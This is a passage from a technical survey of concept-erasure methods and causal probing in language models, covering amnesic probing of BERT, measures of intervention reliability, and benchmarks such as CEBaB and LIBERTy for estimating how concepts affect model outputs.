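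MANCE (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) moves each vector only in directions in which natural activations vary. It trains a non-linear probe and, for each vector, computes the direction that most changes the probe's prediction. It then finds the nearest unedited vectors, estimates the main directions in which they differ from one another, and keeps only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those. Each step is small compared with the distance to the neighbours, and the probe is retrained every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that reduces differences in how the two classes vary.

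Avitan and colleagues compared erasers in 39 settings, combining 13 language models with three properties: gender, safety, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). In each setting they also tracked a second property that the eraser was supposed to preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a new non-linear probe for the erased property was than the majority guess, when the second property could lose at most 1 or 5 points of accuracy. Brackets show the number of settings in which a method met the limit.

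| Method | Leakage, loss of at most 1 point | Leakage, loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

MANCE++ leaves the least information on average, but under the stricter limit that average excludes six settings where it did too much damage. The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain because Avitan and colleagues report Obliviator's results inconsistently. Another of their tables counts only 13 settings in which Obliviator met either limit, with no leakage in any of them. Restricting MANCE++ to natural directions seems to matter, since a version without the restriction left between 5.7 and 10 points of leakage.

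For interpretability, an erased vector is most useful if researchers can put it back into the network and run the later layers. INLP, LEACE and MANCE return a vector of the original size. Obliviator may return one with a different number of dimensions, which, as Avitan and colleagues point out, the next layer can't accept. Simai and colleagues' method produces a code that a decoder must turn back into an activation, and the decoder needs some value for the property that the code leaves out.

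## Does removing a property show whether the model was using it?

After an eraser such as INLP removes a property from a network's activations, researchers can run the later layers on the edited activations and see whether the output gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into a test of whether a network uses a property that a probe can read.

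### The inference and its two controls

The reasoning has four steps:

1. A probe can read the property from the activations at some point in the network.
2. The edit removes the property from those activations in every form that later layers could use.
3. The edit leaves intact all the other information that later layers use.
4. If the network now does worse at its task, it was using the property at that point. If it does as well as before, it was not.

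Training a probe checks the first step, but the rest depends on the eraser. If it leaves part of the property behind, the network may perform as before, and researchers will wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the property. If it removes other information too, performance may drop even though the network never used the property. Barez and colleagues warn that both faults confound the conclusion.

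Elazar and colleagues introduced two controls for the risk of removing too much. The first removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this does as much damage as INLP, the damage from INLP is no evidence that the network uses the property. The second adds a short code for the property's correct value to each edited vector, then retrains the step that produces the output while keeping the rest of the network frozen. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

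Deleting x1 from the toy network for "x1 and x2" makes it answer "false" to everything, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent. Deleting a random direction instead, which is the first control, lowers accuracy to 79 percent on average. About 17 percent of directions leave all four answers correct, and the rest make the network get (1,1) wrong. The network certainly uses x1, but this control can barely show it because the layer has only two dimensions and either deletion removes one of them.

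The second control works better here. The edited activations still contain x2, so a retrained output step that also receives x1 gets every answer right. In the correlated version of the data, where INLP deleted x2 along with x1, accuracy falls to 60 percent. Giving x1 back raises it only to 90 percent, which shows that the edit removed something besides x1.

### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues applied the test to the last layer of BERT, which they asked to predict each word in a text. In their first experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it started from an accuracy of about 94 percent. They removed six grammatical properties, one at a time:

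| Property removed | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word prediction after INLP | After random removal | After INLP, with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (41 classes) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named-entity label (19) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
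| Start of a phrase (2) | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase (2) | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as being its subject. The result is clearest for coarse part of speech, where removing the property lowers accuracy by 32 points and removing random directions lowers it by fewer than 5. Supplying the part-of-speech labels restores all the lost accuracy. Named-entity labels, which mark names such as those of people and places, show a smaller effect of the same kind. Phrase boundaries have no measurable importance at this point in the network, although a probe finds them easily.

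The result for dependency labels is weak. Removing random directions also leaves the model almost useless, and restoring the dependency labels brings accuracy back only to 73.8 percent. Elazar and colleagues conclude that INLP also removed some unrelated features.

Probe accuracy did not track importance (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.87). But with only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant, so the results for phrase boundaries are better evidence that probe accuracy and importance can differ. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance, because INLP removed far more of the vector for some than for others.

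BERT's errors are some evidence that the edit removed part of speech and not just information in general. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, which lowered its accuracy before the edit to 57 percent. Removing coarse part of speech then cut accuracy from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 percent on determiners (words such as "the"), but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. BERT predicted a noun or a verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the edit. We would expect such mistakes if BERT had lost information about which kind of word belonged in the gap.

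### The re-run with other erasers

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the three properties whose data they could obtain, comparing INLP with mean projection and LEACE. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy when the words were included in its input. Accuracy was 94.1 percent before any edit. The figures in brackets show accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

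| Eraser | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, dependency labels and fine parts of speech. By the rules of amnesic probing, these results are no evidence that BERT uses either property. The result for fine parts of speech contradicts that of Elazar and colleagues, whose random control left accuracy at 56.5 percent. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in how INLP's classifiers are trained, which affects how many rounds INLP needs.

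Both studies count directions in a way that makes the problem worse. INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels by this count, but a BERT vector has only 768 dimensions. The count is the number of classes multiplied by the number of rounds (41 × 19), and many of those directions overlap. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also measured the rank of the edited data, which is the number of independent dimensions in which the vectors vary. INLP lowered the rank by 629, from 739 to 110.

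Random directions hardly overlap in this sense. Any 768 of them almost certainly span the whole space, so removing 779 deletes the entire vector. The control's accuracy of 4.67 percent is therefore presumably what BERT gets by predicting the same word every time. The control in Elazar and colleagues' second experiment, which removed 820 random directions, also had an accuracy of 4.67 percent.

The control removed every dimension while INLP left 110, so the control unsurprisingly did more damage. A fair comparison would remove 629 random dimensions to match INLP's drop in rank. Until someone runs it, the INLP result for dependency labels is inconclusive rather than negative. Even a fair control might not resolve the question, because deleting most of a layer would probably ruin word prediction whatever property the edit targeted. INLP passes the control for coarse part of speech, where it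 lowered the rank by only 198.

Mean projection and LEACE avoid the difficulty by removing one direction per class, or 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Removing the same number of random directions lowers accuracy by less than half a point, whereas the targeted edits lower it by 4 to 29 points. Both methods also pass the second control, since supplying the true labels brings accuracy back to between 96.6 and 96.8 percent for each property. After INLP, supplying them brought accuracy back to only 87.1 percent for dependency labels and 92.2 percent for fine part of speech. Elazar and colleagues found that labels and retraining add 3 to 4 points even without an edit, so full recovery would be a little above 97 percent rather than 94.1.

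The choice of eraser also changes which property seems to matter most. INLP does the most damage when it removes dependency labels. With the other two methods, removing fine part of speech does two to three times as much damage as removing dependency labels. LEACE also does less damage than mean projection for every property. The re-run is therefore good evidence that BERT's last step uses all three properties, but not of how much it relies on each. The figures are from a single run on one model, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that repeated runs gave similar results.

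LEACE also needs fewer directions than INLP in newer models. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, erased seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, from the activations of three Qwen and Llama models. Deleting a single direction with LEACE lowered the accuracy of a newly trained probe from 0.893 to 0.663, about as far as deleting 20 with INLP (0.669). Deleting 20 random directions left it at 0.891. They did not measure how the deletions affected the models' output.

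### Why a probe takes other features with it

INLP removes whatever its probe uses, and a probe for one property may use features of another. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. Their proof assumes a fixed representation in which some coordinates carry only the probed property and the others carry only features for the network's main task.

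The result concerns probes trained to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Elazar and colleagues used linear support vector machines, which are trained this way. If the task features also separate the two concept classes among the few examples nearest a clean probe's boundary, the trained probe will give the task features some weight, because doing so widens the margin. INLP's first projection then damages the task features, later rounds can't repair them, and enough rounds can delete the whole representation.

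Four examples are enough to show how this works. Suppose that a classifier gives its answer by the sign of the task coordinate and ignores the concept:

| Concept | Concept coordinate | Task coordinate | Task coordinate after one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| present | 3 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| absent | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| absent | −3 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The concept coordinate alone classifies the concept perfectly, with a margin of 1. The task coordinate is positive once and negative once in each class, so its sign doesn't predict the concept across the four examples. But it has the same sign as the concept coordinate in the two examples nearest the boundary. A probe along (1, 0.5) therefore has a wider margin, 1.118, and the max-margin probe points in that direction rather than along (1, 0). Projecting out this direction changes the task coordinate t to 0.8t − 0.4c, where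 c is the concept coordinate. The task classifier, which never used the concept, can then no longer classify two of the four examples.

Elazar and colleagues' controls would probably not catch this mistake. If the two coordinates belonged to a layer with hundreds of others, deleting one random direction would hardly affect the task coordinate. Giving the concept labels back would restore full accuracy, because the labels are related to the missing task information. Adding 1 to the edited task coordinate when the concept is present, and subtracting 1 when it is absent, gives the right sign for all four examples. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that restored accuracy shows that the property can account for the damage, but that the edit may still have removed unrelated properties.

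Mean projection would have avoided the error in this example, because the class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and differ only in the concept coordinate. It does not prevent the error when the task feature is correlated with the concept, because the class averages then differ in the task coordinate too.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens outside the conditions of the proof. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. They then removed the concept with INLP, which should not have harmed the classifiers. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Two others classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept.

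Instead, their accuracy fell. The researchers varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed in the data given to INLP, from half the time (no correlation) upwards. With any correlation, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier's accuracy to chance, and it reduced the tweet classifiers' accuracy to below 60 percent, where chance is 50 percent. On an artificial task, accuracy fell to chance even without correlation. Under amnesic probing, each of these drops would have counted as evidence that the classifier used the concept.

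Stopping early can also make the classifier more sensitive to the concept. On the artificial task, with labels that agreed 80 percent of the time, the researchers examined the classifier when its accuracy first dropped. At that point, changing the concept in the input shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit. This happens because the edited task coordinate depends partly on the concept, as the fourth column of the table shows.

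Better probes would not help if the network stores two features along the same line. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied small networks that represent 16 features in four dimensions, where two of the features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. Deleting B's direction more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457, and LEACE raised it to 0.0440. Removing B would therefore hurt a network even if it needed only A. When two directions are close but not opposite, a linear edit can delete one and keep the other, but Samanta and colleagues prove that it must then amplify some activations, and more so the closer the directions are.

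### When nothing happens after the edit

An unchanged output is also hard to interpret. Elazar and colleagues deleted properties from BERT's earlier layers and trained new probes on later layers. When the input words weren't masked, deleting coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had rebuilt most of it, perhaps from non-linear traces that INLP doesn't remove. The researchers also left BERT's special marker tokens unedited, which may have kept some of the information.

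The null result for phrase boundaries is similarly limited because it applies only to the last layer. When the words were hidden, deleting phrase boundaries from middle layers reduced accuracy somewhat. BERT may therefore use this information in earlier layers but not in the last one.

Erasing a property can affect a model's output even if a probe can read the property again later in the network. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes using LEACE to erase a quantity related to an object's spatial extent after the first block of a network. After one more attention step, a linear probe could read the quantity almost as well as before. But the edit still lowered the paper's measure of the output by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control in which LEACE erased a shuffled version of the same labels. This control is stricter than erasing random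 directions because LEACE is fitted in the same way on the same data.

The size of an effect can depend heavily on what the edit removes. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models handle cause and effect, deleting one chosen direction reduced an effect on the model's output probabilities by 96 percent. LEACE, which should remove everything a linear probe could read about the label, reduced it by only 22 percent, less than the 32 percent for a comparison direction. A random direction made almost no difference. Using LEACE alone would therefore have suggested a much weaker link between the representation and the output. Pushing activations along the chosen direction did not change the model's stated answer, but inserting the whole hidden state from a matching example did.

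Removing a property sometimes changes performance in the opposite direction from what a hypothesis predicts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which a small language model assigns a higher probability to the wrong name than to the correct one in sentences like those used to study indirect object identification. One hypothesis was that a direction marking a name as repeated caused the errors. If so, deleting it should have helped, but doing so consistently made the model worse, while deleting random or shuffled directions changed almost nothing. The information affected the output but did not cause the errors. Amnesic probing can show that a property matters without showing how the network uses it.

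### Measuring the edit itself

Researchers can measure how well an edit worked before they interpret its effect, instead of relying on controls afterward. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) propose two measures. Intervention completeness is how fully an edit changes the target property, and intervention selectivity is how little it changes other properties. Some of the published findings differ from those in their 2024 preprint of the paper.

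Both measures use validation probes, which the researchers train on separate data and unedited activations, then keep fixed after the edit. An ordinary test of erasure trains a new probe on the edited activations, but Canby and colleagues argue that this measures something different. A frozen network can't learn a new way to read the edited activations, so the test should check whether a probe trained on normal activations can still read the property.

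Let P̂ be the probabilities that the validation probe gives to the property's values after the edit. The distance between two sets of probabilities, written TV for total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences. It runs from 0 to 1. For an edit that switches the property to a new value, completeness is

c = 1 − TV(P̂, P*)

where P* gives the new value a probability of 1. For an edit that deletes a property with k possible values, the goal is a uniform distribution U, in which every value is equally likely:

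c = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · TV(P̂, U)

The factor k/(k − 1) stretches the scale so that the worst case is 0. Selectivity compares the probe's probabilities for another property before the edit (Q) and after it (Q̂):

s = 1 − TV(Q̂, Q)/m

Here m is the largest distance from Q that is possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of average completeness C and average selectivity S:

R = 2CS/(C + S)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so doing nothing, which is perfectly selective, earns a reliability of 0.

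Suppose an edit is meant to delete whether a noun is singular or plural, but the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 afterwards. That is 0.4 from 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the probability of "singular" for a different noun has moved from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is 0.32.

### Flipping a property instead of deleting it

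One of the edits they tested is AlterRep, which Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, developed to study how BERT handles grammar. It starts by running INLP and keeping the classifiers. It then keeps the part of the vector that INLP would delete, but makes every classifier give the same chosen answer. With classifier directions w of length 1, the two edited vectors are

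h⁺ = h_N + α · Σ |w·h| w

h⁻ = h_N − α · Σ |w·h| w

where h_N is what INLP would leave, and α sets the strength of the edit. If a classifier already gives the chosen answer, its part of the vector keeps its sign. Otherwise the sign flips, which moves the vector to the mirror-image position on the other side of the classifier's boundary.

In the toy network, the rotated coordinate y1 has an average of 0.5, and it is 0.5 above that average when x1 is 1 and 0.5 below it when x1 is 0. With α = 1, flipping x1 exchanges these two values, which is the interchange intervention that succeeded on every pair of inputs. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues used α = 4 in their main experiments. Here, switching x1 on with α = 4 would move y1 to 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5, a value that no input produces. For the input (0,0), the score would become 1.282 × 2.5 − 1.8 = 1.405, so the network would answer "true" even though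 x2 is 0. A large α can therefore change an output that a real change in the property would not affect. In their BERT experiments, the trends were similar for other values of α.

Flipping a property also allows a more specific prediction than deleting it. If a model uses the subject's number to choose between "lock" and "locks", deleting the number should reduce its accuracy to chance, while flipping it should make the model choose the wrong form nearly every time. General damage to the activations could explain chance accuracy, but would not easily explain such systematic errors.

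Canby and colleagues used this task, with sentences from Wikipedia such as "the boy with the keys ... the door". The target property was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). The 2024 preprint gives these scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
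|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, flips | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | non-linear, flips | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | linear, deletes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, deletes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM trains a non-linear probe and shifts every activation by a fixed amount in the direction that moves the probe's output towards the new value. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6 percent of the time. At most settings, AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time, which matches the flipping prediction.

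AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers but differ in completeness. In the preprint, Canby and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from trying to delete a property at all. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives another valid sentence, and the network's activations for that sentence represent a plural subject. But no English sentence has a subject with no number, so deleting number creates activations that correspond to no possible input.

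The validation probes could also be the problem. They were never trained on activations without number, so nothing in their training makes them output 50:50 for such activations. Canby and colleagues raise this possibility. In the toy network, INLP deletes x1 by setting y1 to 0, the value y1 normally has when x1 is 0. A validation probe would then give a probability of 1 that x1 is 0, and completeness would be 0, although no new probe could recover anything about x1. Setting y1 to its average of 0.5 destroys the same information, but the probe would then output 50:50 and completeness would be 1.

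The low score has some basis, because the toy network's last step also treats y1 = 0 as x1 = 0. For the frozen network, INLP has therefore set the property to a particular value. Completeness measures what a fixed decoder reads from the edited activations, which is relevant to the network's behaviour but differs from how much information remains.

The published paper covers GPT-2 and three Pythia models as well as BERT, and its results make it less convincing that deletion failed because no noun lacks number. If that were the reason, deletion should fail on every English-language model, but AlterRep is more reliable than INLP on BERT and GPT-2 and not on the Pythia models. The preprint found non-linear edits more reliable than linear ones only in early and middle layers, whereas the published paper finds them almost always more reliable. It also finds that every method becomes less selective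 as it becomes more complete, and that more complete and reliable edits change the model's behaviour more.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, edit the hidden state without a probe. They argue that a probe's boundary may not match how the model uses the property. Their method computes which change to the hidden state would most increase the score of one word, such as "are", relative to another, such as "is", and moves the hidden state in that direction in small steps. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on Pythia-70M, it scored higher on reliability than earlier methods.

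This approach is well suited to controlling a model, but it doesn't support the inference that amnesic probing was meant to support. The method chooses its direction for its effect on the verb, so a changed verb is not evidence that the model uses grammatical number. The validation probe's result is informative because it shows whether the edit that changed the verb also changed the number encoded in the hidden state.

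## How large is a concept's effect on what a model outputs?

Circuit analysis and concept erasure both work on a network's activations. Researchers can also leave the network's internals alone and measure a concept effect, which is the change in the model's output when a real-world concept in the input changes, such as the food at the restaurant a review describes, and everything else is held fixed.

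### From the meal to the predicted rating

Suppose a model reads a restaurant review and predicts its star rating. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, draw a causal diagram of how such a prediction comes about. In simplified form, with each arrow meaning "influences", it is

circumstances of the visit → food, service, ambiance, noise → review → predicted rating

The circumstances, written U, are everything else about the visit and the diner, including the diner's mood. They can also affect the review directly, for example by changing its wording.

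Reviews that praise the food also tend to differ from other reviews in service and mood, because a restaurant with a good kitchen often has good waiters too, and a cheerful diner may praise everything. If we measure the effect of food by comparing the model's average predictions for the two groups, the result therefore includes the effects of service and mood, a problem called confounding.

In the toy network for "x1 and x2" we can calculate the error. Take the correlated data from the section on null-space projection, where x1 and x2 agree in 80 percent of the inputs. Inputs with x2 = 1 score 1.367 higher on average than inputs with x2 = 0. But switching x2 on and leaving x1 alone raises the score by only 0.598. The rest comes from x1, which is 1 in 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second:

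0.598 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 1.282 = 1.367

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) show that confounding can also distort the results of a method that uses a network's internal activations. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change its classification. Goyal and colleagues then applied TCAV, which finds a direction in the activations that separates examples with a concept from examples without it, and measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the score of a class. TCAV gave colour an importance of 1.0, the maximum, although the true effect was zero.

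### The average effect and the effect on one example

Goyal and colleagues define the average effect of a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0) as

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(X) is the model's output for input X, and E is an average over inputs. do(C = 1) means that we intervene to set the concept C to 1, rather than select inputs where it is already 1.

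The effect on a single example starts from a review x that someone actually wrote in circumstances u. Abraham and colleagues define the effect of changing the concept to a new value c′ as

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

The first term is an average because the same visit could have led to reviews with different wording. Researchers usually have only one altered text x′, called a counterfactual, so they calculate f(x′) − f(x).

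A concept's average effect can be small even when its individual effects are large, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a network answers "true" when exactly one of two binary inputs, x1 and x2, is 1, and "false" otherwise. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 changes the answer from "false" to "true" when x2 is 0, and from "true" to "false" when x2 is 1. If x2 is 0 and 1 equally often, the average effect is zero even though every answer changes.

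The meaning of "everything else held fixed" depends on the causal diagram. In a set of job applications, for example, an applicant's age influences their years of experience. The total effect of age includes its effect through experience, while the direct effect holds experience fixed. The same distinction can be applied to components inside a network, instead of concepts in the world such as experience.

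### Finding a text that nobody wrote

Nobody can observe the review the same diner would have written after a worse meal, so every estimate relies on a substitute. Having people write the substitute is accurate but slow and expensive.

Simple rules are enough to change some concepts in a text. A program can change a person's gender in a sentence by swapping the name and pronouns. It can also make grammatical edits, such as making a subject and its verb plural. Rules don't work for a concept such as the topic of a review, since changing the topic would mean rewriting the whole text.

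In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompt a language model to rewrite a text with one concept changed, and tell it which confounding concepts to keep as they are. To estimate the total effect, they leave any concept that the changed one influences off that list.

Matching uses only texts that already exist. To estimate the effect of bad food on a prediction, the researcher takes a review, finds another that criticises the food but agrees with the first on service, ambiance and noise, and compares the model's outputs for the two. In the toy network, matching (1,1) with (1,0) gives exactly the right effect for x2, because x1 is the same in both. Real reviews also differ in ways that aren't labelled. Gat and colleagues therefore train an encoder, a network that turns texts into vectors, to place each text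 near its counterfactuals and far from texts that differ in the wrong concepts. They use a language model to write counterfactuals only during this training, which makes matching up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

### Training a second model to forget

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, avoid the need for a new text by changing the model's representation of the old one. They train a second copy of BERT to forget the concept, and compare predictions based on the two copies:

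1. Continue BERT's original training on texts from the task. BERT learns to predict hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another.
2. At the same time, train a small classifier to predict the treated concept, the one whose effect we want to know, from BERT's vectors. Reverse the sign of the gradient before it reaches BERT, so that BERT's weights change in the direction that makes this classifier worse.
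3. Also train a classifier for a control concept, which is correlated with the treated concept but should survive. Pass its gradient to BERT unchanged, so that BERT keeps the information.
4. Train one task classifier on the original BERT's vectors and another on the altered copy's, and compare their outputs for every test text.

The first three steps minimise a single loss:

L = L(hidden words) + L(next sentence) + L(control concept) − λ · L(treated concept)

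λ sets how strongly training favors removing the concept from BERT's representations. The estimated effect is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, averaged over the test texts. If the probabilities for three classes go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect for that text is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

The toy network shows why a control concept is needed. On the correlated data, INLP removed x2 along with x1. For the input (1,1), this lowers the score by 1.880, from 0.080 to −1.800. Switching off x1 alone lowers it by only 1.282, and the other 0.598 is the effect of x2. Preserving x2 as a control concept is meant to avoid counting its effect as part of x1's.

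Feder and colleagues tested the method on 33,738 sentences generated from templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". The task was to name the person's mood, and the concepts were gender and race. They found the true effect by swapping names and pronouns. In some versions of the data, they made the concept correlate with the mood so that a classifier would learn to rely on it.

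| Concept | Correlation with mood | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are much closer to the true effects than INLP's in every row. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates because it doesn't protect the control concept. They describe CausaLM's estimates as very similar to the true effects, which is fair for the larger effects, but for race in the uncorrelated data the estimate is more than three times the true value. One possible reason is that CausaLM compares two separately trained classifiers, which will disagree a little for reasons unrelated to the concept. Absolute differences can't cancel out, so these disagreements add to the estimate.

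The paper also compares the true effect of gender, 0.210, with the simple difference between sentences about men and sentences about women, 0.057. The simple method averages the outputs before taking absolute values, whereas the true effect uses the absolute value of the change in each sentence. Changes in opposite directions therefore cancel only in the simple method, which could give too low a figure even without confounding.

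Feder and colleagues also checked what information the altered copy had lost. New classifiers could predict gender from its vectors only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Researchers can run these checks without counterfactual texts, but they can't detect damage to concepts they didn't control for. The method can also only remove a concept, not change its value, such as from male to female.

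### CEBaB: restaurant reviews with human edits

Testing these estimates on natural text requires examples where the effect is known. Abraham and colleagues built such a set, CEBaB, from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant website OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to edit each review so that one aspect became positive, negative or unmentioned and the rest stayed the same. In the paper's example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the rating drops from four stars to two.

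The editing produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it a star rating. The majority label matched the edit's goal 99 percent of the time. The edits are still a somewhat noisy standard, because two edits of the same review with the same goal often received different final ratings. Across 176 such pairs, the ratings mostly differed by no more than one star.

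Abraham and colleagues then trained several models to predict the ratings, using only one text from each group of related edits so that the models couldn't learn the effects from the pairs. Changing a text's description of the food from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's predictions by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so service seems to affect BERT's predictions more than it affects human ratings.

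To score an explanation method, they compare its predicted effect for each pair of texts with the actual change in the model's outputs, and average the errors. The output is a list of probabilities, one for each star rating, so an effect has a direction (which ratings gain and which lose) and a size. The table shows three kinds of error for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | Direction | Size | Both combined |
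|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on the four aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Matching, intended as a simple baseline, picks a real review that has the right aspect labels, as predicted by another model. It beats or nearly equals every other method at estimating the direction and size of an effect. INLP does slightly better on direction, but its errors in size are worse than a random guess, and for GPT-2 its errors in direction are no better than random either. Deleting a property with INLP is therefore a poor way to measure the size of that property's effect, even where it correctly indicates which outputs the property favours.

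INLP and CausaLM are at a disadvantage in this test because many of the edits change an aspect from negative to positive. Both methods can only estimate the effect of removing the aspect, and they don't receive its new value. It is harder to explain why INLP did much worse than CausaLM on the template sentences but does better here on direction and on the combined error.

Later methods did better on CEBaB by using counterfactual texts. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model to imitate the model being explained on original and counterfactual texts. Gat and colleagues object that every model explained needs a new proxy. They found that counterfactuals written by a language model gave the best explanations, and that averaging over several counterfactuals improved every method they tried.

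### LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a known causal model

An edit by a crowdworker is one person's guess at what the diner would have written. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this guesswork by making up the people and circumstances that the texts describe. They built three sets of synthetic texts: interviews with nurses, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. A model uses these texts to predict whether the nurse will experience violence at work, which disease the poster has, and how qualified the applicant is.

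In each set, formulas determine the concepts. In the nurse interviews, for example, age and experience each fall into three groups, numbered 0 to 2, and

experience = 0.8 × age + noise, rounded and kept between 0 and 2

The language model GPT-4o then writes a text from the concept values, a template and a short description of the person. It always outputs the most probable next word, so the same instructions should give the same text.

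Toker and colleagues create a counterfactual by changing one concept, recalculating everything that depends on it, and having GPT-4o write the text again with the same noise, template and description. For a nurse in the youngest age group with noise of 0.1, the formula for experience gives 0.1, which rounds to group 0 (4 to 9 years). Moving the nurse to the oldest age group raises the result to 1.7, which rounds to group 2 (20 to 25 years). The new interview therefore changes both age and experience, so the measured effect of age is a total effect.

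The reference is exact for this artificial world if GPT-4o expresses the concepts it receives. Human annotators could find or infer 94.2 percent of the concept values in the texts, but only 84.7 percent in the job applications.

The table below shows average results for effects on single examples. The error combines the three distances from CEBaB. Order is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly ranks two concept changes by how much they raise an output, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

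| Method | Error, all three sets | Order, all three sets | Error, disease | Order, disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
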